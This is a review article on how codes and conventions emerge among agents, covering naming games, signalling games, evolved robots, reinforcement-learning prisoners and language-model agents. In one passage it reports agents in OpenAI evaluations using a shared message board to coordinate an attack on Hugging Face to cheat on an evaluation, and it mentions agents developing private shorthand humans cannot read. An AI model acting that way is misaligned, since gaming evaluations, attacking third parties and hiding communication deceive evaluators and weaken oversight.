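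Early on, the number of words grows quickly because agents who have never met invent different ones. Each successful exchange then removes some of the competing words, and a word that many agents know is more likely to succeed, so eventually only one remains. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, a review that reuses the title of the 2006 paper, Baronchelli (2026) notes that the change from disagreement to agreement was more abrupt in larger populations.

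In the naming game both agents can see the object, so neither has private information. The game is closer to the two doors game, but with many players who can add as many doors as they like. The scout and the carrier have to solve this coordination problem and also make the signal depend on something only the scout can see.

Baronchelli and Damon Centola tested the idea on people in 2015. They paired players, showed both the same face, and rewarded them if they gave it the same name. Players saw their partner's choice but not the rest of the group's. When any two players could be paired, one name spread until everyone used it. When the network limited who could be paired, different names could survive in different parts of it.

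In 2025 Ashery, Baronchelli and colleagues ran a similar game with language models. These populations also settled on shared conventions, but some favoured particular options even when the individual models did not. Chance alone would pick each of two equivalent conventions about equally often. According to Baronchelli, later work found that changing the size of the group could strengthen a bias, create one, or reverse a single model's preference. Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict which convention a group will choose.

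Language models can also agree on words they invent. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) showed agents computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each round, a speaker and a hearer saw the same picture, each gave a word for it, and both learned whether the words matched. In one run with five agents and five pictures, the agents first matched in round 35 and last failed to match around round 165.

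Agreement took much longer in larger groups with more pictures to name. Two agents with three pictures needed 16 rounds on average to reach 95% agreement, and 20 agents with ten pictures needed 4,572. The larger group needed more rounds partly because only two agents play in each round, but each of its agents still took part in about 457 rounds. That is about 46 rounds per picture, compared with about five in the smaller group.

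Agents have also developed terms without being asked to. Baronchelli describes an experiment called Emergence World, in which small groups of language-model agents interacted for days or weeks. One group began calling independent reviewers "cold hands", and its members soon used the phrase without explaining it. The researchers ran each world only once, so it is unclear how reliably this happens. In another case, agents in OpenAI evaluations found a shared message board, where words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" began to have practical effects. The agents used the board to organise, among other things, an attack on the company Hugging Face, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. All these agents already knew English, so they were adding conventions to an existing language, which is easier than creating a code from nothing.

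### Coordinating without understanding

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that two agents that take turns as sender and receiver often understand the signals differently, even when they succeed every time.

In one signalling game, the sender sees a red or a green state, and the receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. One action is right for red and the other for green, but the agents don't know which is which. Both see the signal and the reward, but only the sender sees the state and only the receiver sees the action. Each agent keeps one tally of how well its signals worked when it was sending and another of how well its actions worked when it was receiving.

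Suppose that red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. The pair could settle on these rules for two signals, X and Y:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends on seeing red | X | Y |
| Sends on seeing green | Y | X |
| On receiving X | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| On receiving Y | opens the switch | closes the switch |

This works in all four possible cases, but the pair has two codes, one for each direction. For example, when agent 1 sees red, it sends X and agent 2 correctly opens the switch, whereas agent 1 would close the switch on receiving X. If agent 1 assumed that both agents used the signals in the same way, it would wrongly conclude that red requires closing the switch.

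Kondylidis and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the full reward, but the receiver did what the sender would have done in only 49% of cases. In about 40% of the runs the two agents always read the signals the same way, and in another 40% they always read them in opposite ways. We would expect an even split if the agents settled on a code for each direction of communication independently.

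The problem appeared when a third agent joined. Agent 1 might send it X to mean red while agent 2 sent it X to mean green, and the agents in this experiment did not keep separate records for each partner. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was only 0.80, on a scale where a success earns 1 and a failure −1. The groups that had started with a shared reading recovered, while the others mostly did not.

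When three agents could all interact from the start, they nearly always developed a shared way of reading signals. The average reward was 0.99, and the receiver did what the sender would have done 98% of the time. Agents 1 and 2 both have to send signals that agent 3 reads correctly, so they must send the same way. Since agent 1 also has to read agent 2's signals correctly, it must read signals the way it sends them. Once the three had a shared code, a fourth agent could join without lasting trouble.

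Three agents aren't enough for a shared reading if two of them never meet. In that version the agents again earned almost the full reward, but the receiver did what the sender would have done only half the time. Once all three could meet, the average reward dropped to 0.71. Four agents in two groups, who at first met only members of the other group, had the same problem. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared reading requires at least three agents who all interact with one another.

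By the same reasoning, a slightly weaker condition would be enough. In a ring of five agents who each talk only to their two neighbours, perfect coordination forces everyone to use the signals in the same way. Four agents in a ring could coordinate perfectly with two different codes, if every second agent sent by one code and read by the other, and the remaining two did the reverse.

The misunderstandings also depend on the agents not knowing which action suits which state. If a scout and a carrier swapped jobs, both would know to walk north for a load in the north, so either could notice that it was showing red for north but walking south on red. When agents can't check their signals this way, Kondylidis and colleagues suggest training a pair with a third agent, which can leave once all three coordinate.

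## Whether the need for information produces a code

A code is useful only if the receiver needs information that the sender has, but agents with this need may still fail to develop one. Testing whether the need produces a code takes an experiment that varies only the need and counts how often a code appears. The few such experiments suggest that agents tend to drop a code, or never develop one, when they can get the information in another way.

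### Two robots looking for food

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, simulated two small wheeled robots in a walled arena one metre square. A circular food zone with a radius of 10 cm lay somewhere on the floor, and a robot could detect it only by driving over it. Each robot could also switch a one-bit signal on or off. Its partner could detect the signal's direction and strength, but nothing connected the signal with food.

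A population of 48 controllers, each a small neural network, evolved for 150 generations. Both robots in a pair used the same controller. The pair's score was the average share of a 60-second trial that the two robots spent on the food. Signalling itself was neither rewarded nor penalized. After each run of evolution, Montes-Gonzalez tested the best controller in 100 new trials.

In one version the robots also had a compass that gave the direction of the food and how near it was. They drove almost straight to the food and scored 0.928. By generation 65 the population was signalling less than 1.5% of the time, and by generation 90 it had stopped.

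Without the compass, three separate runs of evolution produced three different ways of finding food. The table shows how often each pair signalled and how it scored. It also shows the scores when Montes-Gonzalez blocked the signal or made it seem to come from a random direction.

| Run | Signals while on the food | Signals elsewhere | Score | Signal blocked | Direction scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
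| 1. Signal means "food here" | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| 2. No signal | 0% | 0% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| 3. Beacon | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |
| With compass | 0% | 0% | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.928 |

In run 1, a robot that found the food signalled, and its partner drove towards it. In run 3, the robots signalled nearly all the time, with interruptions on the food, so each could steer by the other's position. The score of 0.103 probably exaggerates how much this beacon mattered, because those robots had evolved with a signal that was almost always on, and losing it may have disrupted their controller for other reasons. Scrambling the direction avoids this problem, and the score still fell to 0.203.

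The three scores without a compass do not differ significantly. Pairs that had come to rely on a signal did poorly without it, but a pair that had never used one found the food just as well. A signal was therefore of little value in this arena, and the experiment so far shows little about what happens when agents need one badly.

Montes-Gonzalez therefore evolved three more pairs in an arena 1.5 metres square, with the same food zone and 90-second trials. The same three strategies appeared, but their scores were now far apart. The pair with a "food here" signal scored 0.551, the silent pair 0.387 and the beacon pair 0.229. Each robot in the "food here" pair spent about 15 seconds longer on the food than those in the silent pair, yet one of the three runs still produced no signal.

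The beacon pair does not fit well with the idea that agents develop a code because it helps them. Blocking its signal lowered its score from 0.229 to 0.082, so the robots depended on a code that left them worse off than robots with no code. When Montes-Gonzalez moved the pairs from the small arena into the larger one, the ranking was different. The "food here" pair lost 5% of its score, the beacon pair 23% and the silent pair 36%. Each strategy had only one run in each arena, so some of these differences may come from the particular runs rather than the strategies.

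Each condition had only three runs, which also limits what the counts can show. Suppose a signal evolves in one run out of three in the small arena and in nine out of ten in the large one. Three runs would still produce exactly two signalling pairs about 22% of the time in the small arena and 24% in the large one. So the equal counts do not show that the need for information has no effect on how often a code appears. They also do not establish Montes-Gonzalez's conclusion that communication emerges in proportion to the value of the information it conveys.

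The compass result rests on a single run, and a third of the runs without a compass also ended in silence. Still, the result is more convincing because both robots reached the food in every trial, so signalling could hardly have improved their score.

In another set of runs, Montes-Gonzalez kept the need for information the same but changed the controller. He combined the network with built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles, and let evolution adjust their priorities. The three pairs scored about 0.36, and only one used its signal. The avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle, which is a handicap when both robots must gather in the same small circle. Evolution weakened that reflex in all three runs.

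### Signals made from movement

These robots had a signalling channel from the start, a feature Blythe and Scott-Phillips criticize in models of how communication emerges. The robotics researcher M. Quinn had raised the same objection in 2001. Quinn's simulated robots had no such channel and could only move and sense each other. According to Montes-Gonzalez, the model showed that behaviour robots use to coordinate can itself become communicative. The movements of Quinn's robots became signals, much like the return times of Bernard and colleagues' simulated foragers.

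So a need for information can lead agents to use actions they already take as signals. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 publications, Wittner (2026) notes that such signals are often ambiguous, because the receiver must work out which changes in its surroundings a partner intended as signals.

### When food is too easy or too hard to find

Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, varied the need over a much wider range, using simulated colonies of bee-like agents. Workers flew out from a nest to look for patches of food. A worker that found one could, on its return, perform a dance that pointed towards the patch. Other workers could either follow a dance or fly off in a random direction.

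Inherited traits set how precisely each colony's workers pointed, how readily they danced, how often they followed a dance and how far they flew. Dancing precisely and following dances each carried a small penalty. Colonies started with imprecise dances and workers that rarely followed them. Over 60 generations, colonies that gathered more food left more offspring. Chrupała repeated this 50 times for each of 54 combinations of the number and size of food patches, for 2,700 runs in total.

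Precise pointing evolved when food was moderately hard to find. Where large patches were plentiful, workers found them without help, so following a dance gave little advantage. Where patches were tiny or very scarce, pointing did not evolve either, because few workers found food and there were few dances to follow. Dances helped most where patches were few but large.

The colonies with the scarcest food show why a task's difficulty is a poor measure of the need to communicate. Their workers would have gained a great deal from knowing where the food was, but hardly any worker knew, so the value of communication was close to zero, as it is for a carrier whose scout is blindfolded. Chrupała's results fit the claim that codes appear where communication has value and count against the simpler claim that they appear where life is hard.

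However, the simulation supplied part of the code. A dance always pointed somewhere, and a follower always took its direction as the direction to fly in. The colonies had to evolve precision and attention, but they never had to choose between two equally good meanings for the same dance. The results therefore show when a pointing signal is worth having, but not how agents would agree on the meaning of an arbitrary one.

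### Prisoners and a light switch

Computer scientists studied the question with agents that learn during their lifetime. Their field, *emergent communication*, studies codes that agents develop through learning or evolution rather than being given. Two papers from 2016 began the modern work, using neural networks that learn by trial and error from a reward (reinforcement learning).

The first study, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), used an old puzzle. A warden keeps prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden picks a prisoner at random, possibly one picked before, and takes that prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can see the switch and may flip it. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has visited the room. If this is true, all the prisoners go free, and if it is false,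 they all die. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand.

With unlimited time, one prisoner can act as a counter. Each of the others turns the light on once, the first time they find it off, and only the counter turns it off. With three prisoners, the counter announces after turning the light off twice. This strategy takes 10.5 days on average, but Foerster and colleagues gave their three prisoners only six days, so they needed a faster code. The reward was 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for saying nothing.

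In 1,000 sampled games, the trained agents used the switch to record how many different prisoners had been in the room. Off meant one and on meant two. No position was needed for three, because the third prisoner to enter would see the light on and announce at once. Here is a possible game, if the switch starts at off:

| Day | Visitor | Finds the switch | What the visitor can work out | Leaves the switch |
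|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | off | Nobody has been here before | off |
| 2 | Ann | off | Nobody new has come | off |
| 3 | Ben | off | One other prisoner has been here | on |
| 4 | Ann | on | One other prisoner has been here | on |
| 5 | Cat | on | Two others have been here | Cat announces |

All three prisoners visit within six days with probability 1 − 3(2/3)⁶ + 3(1/3)⁶, or about 0.74. With the code above, the prisoners announce in exactly those cases, so they earn 0.74 on average, the most any plan could earn. Without a switch, they would earn 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 if the visitor on the sixth day always announced. They would earn 0.53 if that visitor stayed quiet after visiting on four or five of the earlier days, since the other two prisoners cannot then both have visited. The value of communication is therefore at most 0.21.

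Foerster and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or scrambles one part of a system to see what depended on it. They trained the same agents with the switch disabled. For about 3,500 games the two groups did equally well. After that the agents with a working switch pulled ahead, and only they did better than the rule of always announcing on the last day. This split marks when the agents began to use the switch.

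Four prisoners had ten days, but the switch still had only two positions. Most groups used them to distinguish two earlier visitors from three, so they announced wrongly about 5% of the time. Most runs came close to 90% of the best possible score, but some hardly beat the rule of announcing on the last day, even though they had the same switch and the same need for it.

### The same need, different learners

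Later that year, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of training agents on the same tasks. In one, each agent treated its message as another action and learned from the reward whether the message had been a good choice. In another, the researchers connected the agents during training, so that the receiver's errors directly adjusted the sender's network. After training, the agents could exchange only one-bit messages.

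They also tried both methods with one network shared by all the agents and with a separate network for each. With three prisoners, all four combinations found an optimal policy within 5,000 games. With four prisoners, agents that had separate networks and learned from the reward alone did no better than agents without a switch. The connected agents with a shared network did best.

The difference was larger in a task with handwritten digits. Each of two agents saw one digit and had to name the other's. They could send one bit per step, and only four of their bits arrived in time to be useful, which is enough to tell ten digits apart. Agents trained on the reward alone failed to learn the task, while connected agents developed a binary code and reached the best possible result. Both groups needed the same information, so the training method determined whether a code appeared.

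Foerster and colleagues explain the failure with a smaller example. The sender and the receiver each see one random bit, and the right action for the receiver depends on both. A receiver that doesn't understand the message earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so each of its actions and each of the sender's messages averages zero. A program that learns by comparing average rewards therefore has no basis for choosing between them. Connected agents can learn from each game how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error. The resulting adjustments depend on what both agents saw, so they do not cancel out.

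The number of possible policies makes a chance discovery even less likely. Over ten days, each of four prisoners has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies, and one prisoner's policy is useful only if the others have matching ones.

### Why a weak signal may teach nothing

A code can develop gradually if the receiver gains a little by listening to messages that differ only slightly between situations, because the sender then gains by being clearer. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) points out that this process often fails. If one action is clearly best without any message, the receiver should go on ignoring messages that are close to random.

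The scout and carrier game shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the load is north 80% of the time, and the scout shows the right colour with probability r. As with the carrier's own sensor, the colour is worth following only if r is above 0.8. Below that, the carrier does best by always going north, and raising r makes no difference until it passes 0.8. If the two sites are equally likely, the colour is worth following whenever r is above 0.5.

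Training methods can add to the problem. Programmers often reward agents for varying their actions so that they explore, but this also pushes a sender towards random messages. Eccles and colleagues report that agents often never use the channel. Agents that do start using it can usually develop at least a fairly good code.

They therefore added two learning biases, which are extra rewards during training. One encourages *positive signalling*, in which the sender's messages vary with its situation. It is based on the mutual information between the message m and what the sender has experienced, x:

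I(m, x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

H(m) is the uncertainty about which message the sender will send, and H(m | x) is the uncertainty that remains once you know what the sender has seen. The difference between them is one bit for a scout that shows red for north and blue for south, if the sites are equally likely. It is zero for a scout that chooses colours at random or always shows red. Maximising this difference directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues instead aimed for a moderate amount of randomness in each situation.

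The other bias encourages *positive listening*, in which the receiver acts differently because of the message. The bias compares the receiver's choices with those it would make if the messages were blank. For example, a carrier might go north half the time when the message is blank and 90% of the time when it is red. The probability of going to each of the two sites changes by 0.4, for a total score of 0.8.

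Neither bias favours a good code. A scout could earn the signalling reward by reporting the weather, and a carrier could earn the listening reward by walking to the wrong site. The biases give each agent something to learn from while the other still communicates badly. In one test, a sender and a receiver each saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits. A receiver that ignores the message can be right only about one time in ten, because the other digit could be anything from 0 to 9. The biases made this task easier to learn, and in a longer game about searching for treasure they made agents communicate more consistently and perform better.

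### How to tell whether agents use a code

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that looking at the sender alone is not enough to recognise a code in an experiment, because a receiver can ignore even a very informative message.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues introduced the distinction between positive signalling and positive listening. They trained pairs of agents on simple games with payoff tables and a message channel. In some pairs, an agent's messages predicted its own next action, as an announcement of its plans would, but had no effect on the other agent. Lowe and colleagues trace this pattern to the task and the design of the network, so it was a by-product of training. They also found that most of the measures researchers were using at the time could detect signalling but not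 listening.

Counting which actions follow which messages can also miss cases where an agent is listening. Suppose the agents in the two doors game must pick the same door in half of the games and different doors in the other half, and both know which version they are playing. The first agent announces its door truthfully, and the second always responds correctly. Over many games, the second agent goes left after half of the "left" announcements and right after the other half. A simple count would therefore show no connection, although the second agent relies on the message every time.

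Lowe and colleagues' measure, the *causal influence of communication*, avoids this by keeping the game fixed and changing only the message. For each game, it adds up

p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

over every message m and every action a of the receiver. In both versions of the doors game, switching the announcement switches the receiver's door. If the two announcements are equally likely, the measure is one bit, the most that a choice between two doors allows.

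Researchers more often check whether the reward falls when they remove the channel. A team that scores higher with a channel than without one is probably using it somehow, but *Emergent Language* (2024) notes that this drop in reward does not adequately capture how useful the messages are. Removing the channel also changes the input to a network that has never worked without one. Because the beacon robots had this problem, Montes-Gonzalez also scrambled the signal's direction while leaving the signal in place. Lowe and colleagues add that if one training method earns more than another on the same task, its agents may simply act better without communicating any better.

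Inserting messages by hand is the most direct test of how a receiver responds to them. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe what they saw in a few words, such as the direction of their prey. The researchers then put the agents in an empty grid and sent them false reports. A report of prey to the north made an agent more likely to go north. The effect of reporting prey to the west was less clear, because these agents tended to go west even without a message.

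None of these tests shows that a code helps the agents. The beacon robots in the larger arena clearly used their signal but still scored lower than the silent pair.

### Tasks that do not need messages

Many of the standard tasks for communicating agents cannot test whether need produces a code, because agents can do them without one. Of the five tasks that Toquebiau and colleagues used, only one requires messages. In that task, two agents must each go to a landmark, but each knows only where the other should go. In the other four, agents benefit from sharing what they see but do not need to.

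Agents without a channel scored lowest on all five tasks, but this is weaker evidence for communication than it appears. In one of the study's ablations, on a hunting task, agents that learned to describe what they saw but never exchanged a message still did better than agents that had learned no descriptions. Part of the full method's advantage over silent agents must therefore have come from learning to describe the scene rather than from the messages.

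Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, found that messages made little difference in one task from the video game StarCraft for one of the two training methods they started from. They also tested a hunting game in which four agents had to catch two prey, and each catch needed at least two agents. The team received a reward of 20 for a catch and a penalty of 2, 3 or 4, depending on the version, when an agent tried alone. They judge that communication was not critical at the lowest penalty but was necessary at the two higher ones, where agents that could not communicate failed.

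A rough calculation casts some doubt on this reading. Ignoring other factors, trying to catch prey is worthwhile if the chance that a partner joins in is above 9% with the lowest penalty, 13% with the middle one and 17% with the highest. Agents that can see their surroundings should meet any of these thresholds by waiting for a partner to come close. Untrained agents that move at random might not, and could learn to leave prey alone before they learn to cooperate. The higher penalties may therefore have made the task harder to learn without making messages much more valuable.

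*Local Minima Drive Communications in Cooperative Interaction* (Moore, 2023) varies the need for messages more cleanly. Two agents steer one vehicle towards a target. One controls its horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each sees the target only in its own dimension. In open space they need no messages, because each can reduce its own distance to the target. But if a barrier blocks one agent when the other has already lined up with the target, the second has to move away from its goal to free the first, and it cannot see that it should.

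Moore placed two barriers in a fixed position and ran each version 1,000 times. Agents that moved at random whenever they lost sight of the target failed in 64% of runs. When a blocked agent could alert one that had already arrived, the failure rate fell to 13%, and with two more types of message it fell to 0.6%. Not every type of message helped. With three barriers placed at random, agents that exchanged nothing and stopped when they lost sight of the target failed in 77% of runs, while agents that told each other only when their way was clear failed in 85%.

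Moore supplied the messages and their meanings, so the experiment measures the need to communicate but doesn't test whether that need produces a code. A similar task could test this if the agents had a channel whose signals had no preset meanings and the researchers counted the codes that emerged under each arrangement of barriers. Benchmarks rarely vary the need for messages in this way. Some tasks need no messages, and in others, such as games where one agent must name an object for another, every agent always needs them.

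### Keeping a code and starting one

The need for information should do more to preserve codes than to create them. When communication has no value, agents with a code earn no more than agents without one, so nothing stops chance changes from wearing the code away, and any cost of signalling speeds this up. When the value is high, agents that abandon a working code do worse, so learning or selection keeps the code in place. But silence is also stable, however great the need, so it may never give way to a code.

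In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), a guide sent messages to a newcomer that was learning to find its way around a simulated space. The paper used Lowe and colleagues' measure to track how strongly the messages affected the newcomer's next move. Their influence was high early in training and tended to fall as the newcomer became more competent and needed them less, but in one level it grew.

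Agents with the same need for information can differ in whether they get started. In the hunting game, Pina and colleagues tested four methods that gave the agents a communication channel. The agents had the same prey and the same reasons to share what they saw. At the two higher penalties, agents trained with two of the methods learned to hunt successfully, while those trained with the other two never earned a positive reward.

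## How the task shapes the code

Agents that develop a code could usually have settled on another that works just as well. Whether red means north or south, for example, is a matter of chance. But the task influences how many situations a code distinguishes, how long its signals are, and whether agents build them from reusable parts.

### How many distinctions a code draws

A code needs to separate two situations only if they call for different actions. When there are fewer signals than situations, the rewards determine which situations are worth a signal. Suppose there are four sites with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each load is worth 1, and the lamp always shows red or blue. Two colours can direct the carrier to at most two sites, so the best code covers the two most likely ones and gives an average reward of 0.7. If a load at the least likely site is worth 10 instead, that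 site adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the average. The best code then covers that site and the most likely one, and the average reward is 1.4.

The code also depends on whether a near miss is better than a wide one. Suppose the load is equally likely to be at any of ten sites in a row. In one version of the task, the carrier succeeds only if it picks the exact site, while in the other, it does better the closer its pick is to the load.

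| What red and blue mean | Chance of picking the exact site | Average distance from the load, in sites |
|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 10% | 2.5 |
| Odd-numbered and even-numbered sites | 20% | 2.4 |
| The first five and the last five sites | 20% | 1.2 |

If only the exact site counts, the two codes are equally good, and a pair of agents could settle on either. If distance counts, grouping neighbouring sites is much better, so learning should favour signals that stand for ranges of sites.

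Agents can also draw more distinctions than they need if the channel allows it. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two neural networks on a game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. The answerer saw an object, and the questioner had to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Only the questioner knew which two. They had two rounds of dialogue, each a one-symbol question followed by a one-symbol answer. Both received a reward of 1 if the questioner got both attributes right and −10 otherwise.

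The questioner needed to tell apart only 16 combinations for any given task. But when each network had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols to identify the whole object. Two symbols can form 64 × 64 = 4,096 messages, enough for many names per object. For example, symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did symbol 40 followed by 1. This code worked for every object in training, so a more selective one would not have earned more reward.

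### How long the signals are

Signals get shorter when longer ones are penalized. Suppose the load is at one of four sites, some more likely than others, and the scout can flash red (R) or blue (B) several times in a row. The table shows three codes in which no pattern is the beginning of another, so the carrier can always tell when a message has ended.

| Site | Probability | Equal lengths | Short patterns for likely sites | Long patterns for likely sites |
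|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | RR | R | BBB |
| B | 1/4 | RB | BR | BBR |
| C | 1/8 | BR | BBR | BR |
| D | 1/8 | BB | BBB | R |
| Average number of flashes | | 2 | 1.75 | 2.625 |

No code of this kind can average fewer than 1.75 flashes for these four sites. If each flash lowers a pair's reward by c, the pair that uses long patterns for likely sites earns 0.875c less per load than the pair that uses short ones. If c is zero, all three codes earn the same reward.

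Human languages resemble the code with short patterns for likely sites. The linguist George Zipf observed in the first half of the twentieth century that the most frequent words tend to be short. In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether neural networks would develop the same pattern in a signalling game with 1,000 inputs, some far more frequent than others. With no penalty for length, the networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and most messages were close to the maximum length. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and nothing in the game favoured short ones. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the networks gave frequent inputs shorter messages, as in human languages.

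However, an agent penalized for signalling before others understand it may give up signalling altogether. In 2022, Aleksandra Kalinowska and colleagues compared two ways of discouraging unnecessary communication. In one, agents lost some reward for each message. In the other, agents moving through a simulated space had to give up a move whenever they communicated. Both kept agents from communicating more than they needed to, but giving up a move worked better and, unlike the penalty, did not make it harder for a code to develop. It also resembles how people have to pause their work to talk.

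### Signals built from parts

A code is *compositional* if the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. "Red triangle" is compositional because "red" and "triangle" each contribute the same meaning in other phrases. For Kottur and colleagues' 64 objects, a compositional code needs only 12 entries, one for each colour, shape and style, while a code that gives each object its own unrelated name needs 64. Agents can also use a compositional code to describe combinations that none of them has met before.

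The two networks with 64 symbols each had no such message. Kottur and colleagues trained them on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, where they named both attributes correctly only 25.6% of the time.

The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, matching the three attributes and their 12 values. They expected this to produce a word for each value, but it did not. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate the whole task, for example "colour and shape", and its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer used its two symbols together to pick out one of the 16 combinations of values. A symbol's meaning depended on the task and on whether it came first or second.

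Finally, they gave the answerer only four symbols and erased its memory after each answer, so that it could not tell whether a question was the first or the second. This produced a compositional code. The questioner used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. In answer to X, 1 always meant blue and 4 always meant red. In answer to Y, 1 meant a triangle and 2 a square. To find the shape and colour of a red filled square, the questioner sent Y, received 2, sent X and received 4.

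| Vocabulary and memory | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both right, unfamiliar objects | At least one right, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols each | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 for questions, 4 for answers, answerer without memory | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Guessing at random | 6.3% | 6.3% | 43.8% |

If the questioner always asks the same two questions for a given task, the last pair of networks needs a compositional code to succeed on all 64 objects. Each answer is one of four symbols, so two answers can come out in 16 ways, exactly the number of combinations the questioner has to tell apart. The answerer has no memory, so its reply to X depends only on the object. If the questioner asks X and Y to find the colour and shape, those two attributes use up all 16 outcomes, so the reply to X can't vary with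 style. If it asks X and Z to find the colour and style, the reply to X can't vary with shape either, which leaves only colour. By the same reasoning, the reply to Y can depend only on shape and the reply to Z only on style.

So Kottur and colleagues had in effect designed a task that leaves no other solution. They were responding to several recent papers that reported languages people could interpret, which had emerged without being built in. They concluded that such languages don't arise without an explicit need for them. All three pairs of networks performed perfectly on familiar objects, and the reward during training did not depend on unfamiliar ones.

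Most of the remaining mistakes came from the answerer. The questioner asked the right questions, but the answerer sometimes gave the wrong value, such as the wrong colour, for an object it had not seen before. Agents may therefore use a code incorrectly even when it has a message for every new combination.

Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2020 that networks trained on a large enough set of inputs could communicate about new combinations, and that how well they did so was unrelated to how compositional their code was. This contradicts the idea that agents need a compositional code to deal with new combinations. The earlier study by Kottur and colleagues used only 64 objects, about 13 of them unfamiliar, and changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so its results can't separate the effect of a compositional code from that of the restrictions that produced it.

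Chaabouni and colleagues found that compositional codes were easier for new networks to learn, even when those networks were designed differently from the original agents. A pair that never changes gains little from this, but in a group where members come and go, codes that newcomers learn quickly should last longer. If so, codes built from reusable parts may result more from turnover in a population than from the task any one pair faces.

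Language models show a similar effect when they use an artificial language. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), two models learned made-up words that had no internal structure, then used them to identify objects for each other. The words gained enough structure for the pair to communicate successfully. Passing a language on to new models made it easier to learn, as it does in experiments with people, but could also produce degenerate vocabularies, in which too few words cover too many meanings. Pressure to be learnable leads to useful structure only if the agents also need to tell things apart, because a language with one word for everything is the easiest to learn. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs played a similar game and developed vocabularies that they could use reliably.

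### Agents that start with English

Urn learners and newly trained networks begin with meaningless symbols, but agents built from language models already share English. English can express far more than most tasks require, so the question is whether these agents have any reason to depart from it.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing this. It describes a scenario in which a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, falls ill on Earth. A stranger who is with it knows nothing about Veyru medicine and calls a doctor who does. The doctor needs to hear the symptoms and how the patient responds to treatment, and the stranger needs instructions. Each has information that the other lacks, like the questioner and the answerer. The patient gets worse while they talk, and the agents go through the task repeatedly.

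The agents began in plain English and developed new vocabularies and grammars over repeated rounds, although nobody had told them to use a code and they had no reason to hide anything. According to ummid.com's *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), one instruction started as a full English sentence and shrank over several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. A standard keyboard has 94 printable characters other than the space, so there are about 7.3 billion possible five-character strings.

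Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents developed a new language only when they were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on strong models, and had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions.

The postmortem probably matters because adopting a new code takes coordination. A doctor can drop a few words from an instruction without warning, since the stranger can fill them in. But a doctor who sends "@D8fB" gains nothing unless the stranger knows what it means, just as a scout gains nothing by changing its colours alone. A conversation between rounds lets both agents agree on a code in English and switch to it at the same time, which the scout and the carrier could not do.

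Learning an existing language was much easier than inventing one. New agents picked it up by watching others use it, without any explanation, and took an active part in learning it. Agents on weaker models could not have invented the language but could still learn it, so a group of stronger and weaker agents can end up sharing a code.

A separate test of coining names also suggests that proposing a name and adopting one are different abilities. *KoAGE* (2026) studies how language models handle new Korean words, and part of it measures how often groups of four agents come to share a new name. A session counts as successful if at least two agents give the same label when interviewed at the end. When all four agents ran on the same open-weight model, the success rate ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the model. Model size alone does not explain the range, since two models with 32 to 33 billion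 parameters succeeded in 4% and 24% of sessions. For the weakest models, the shared label was often a descriptive phrase rather than a word.

In other groups, each of the four agents ran on a different model: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol or Solar Pro 4. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash agents proposed 25 of the 31 names that these groups came to share. Speaking first does not explain this, because the agent that proposed the shared name spoke first in only eight of 32 sessions.

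### When nothing rewards brevity

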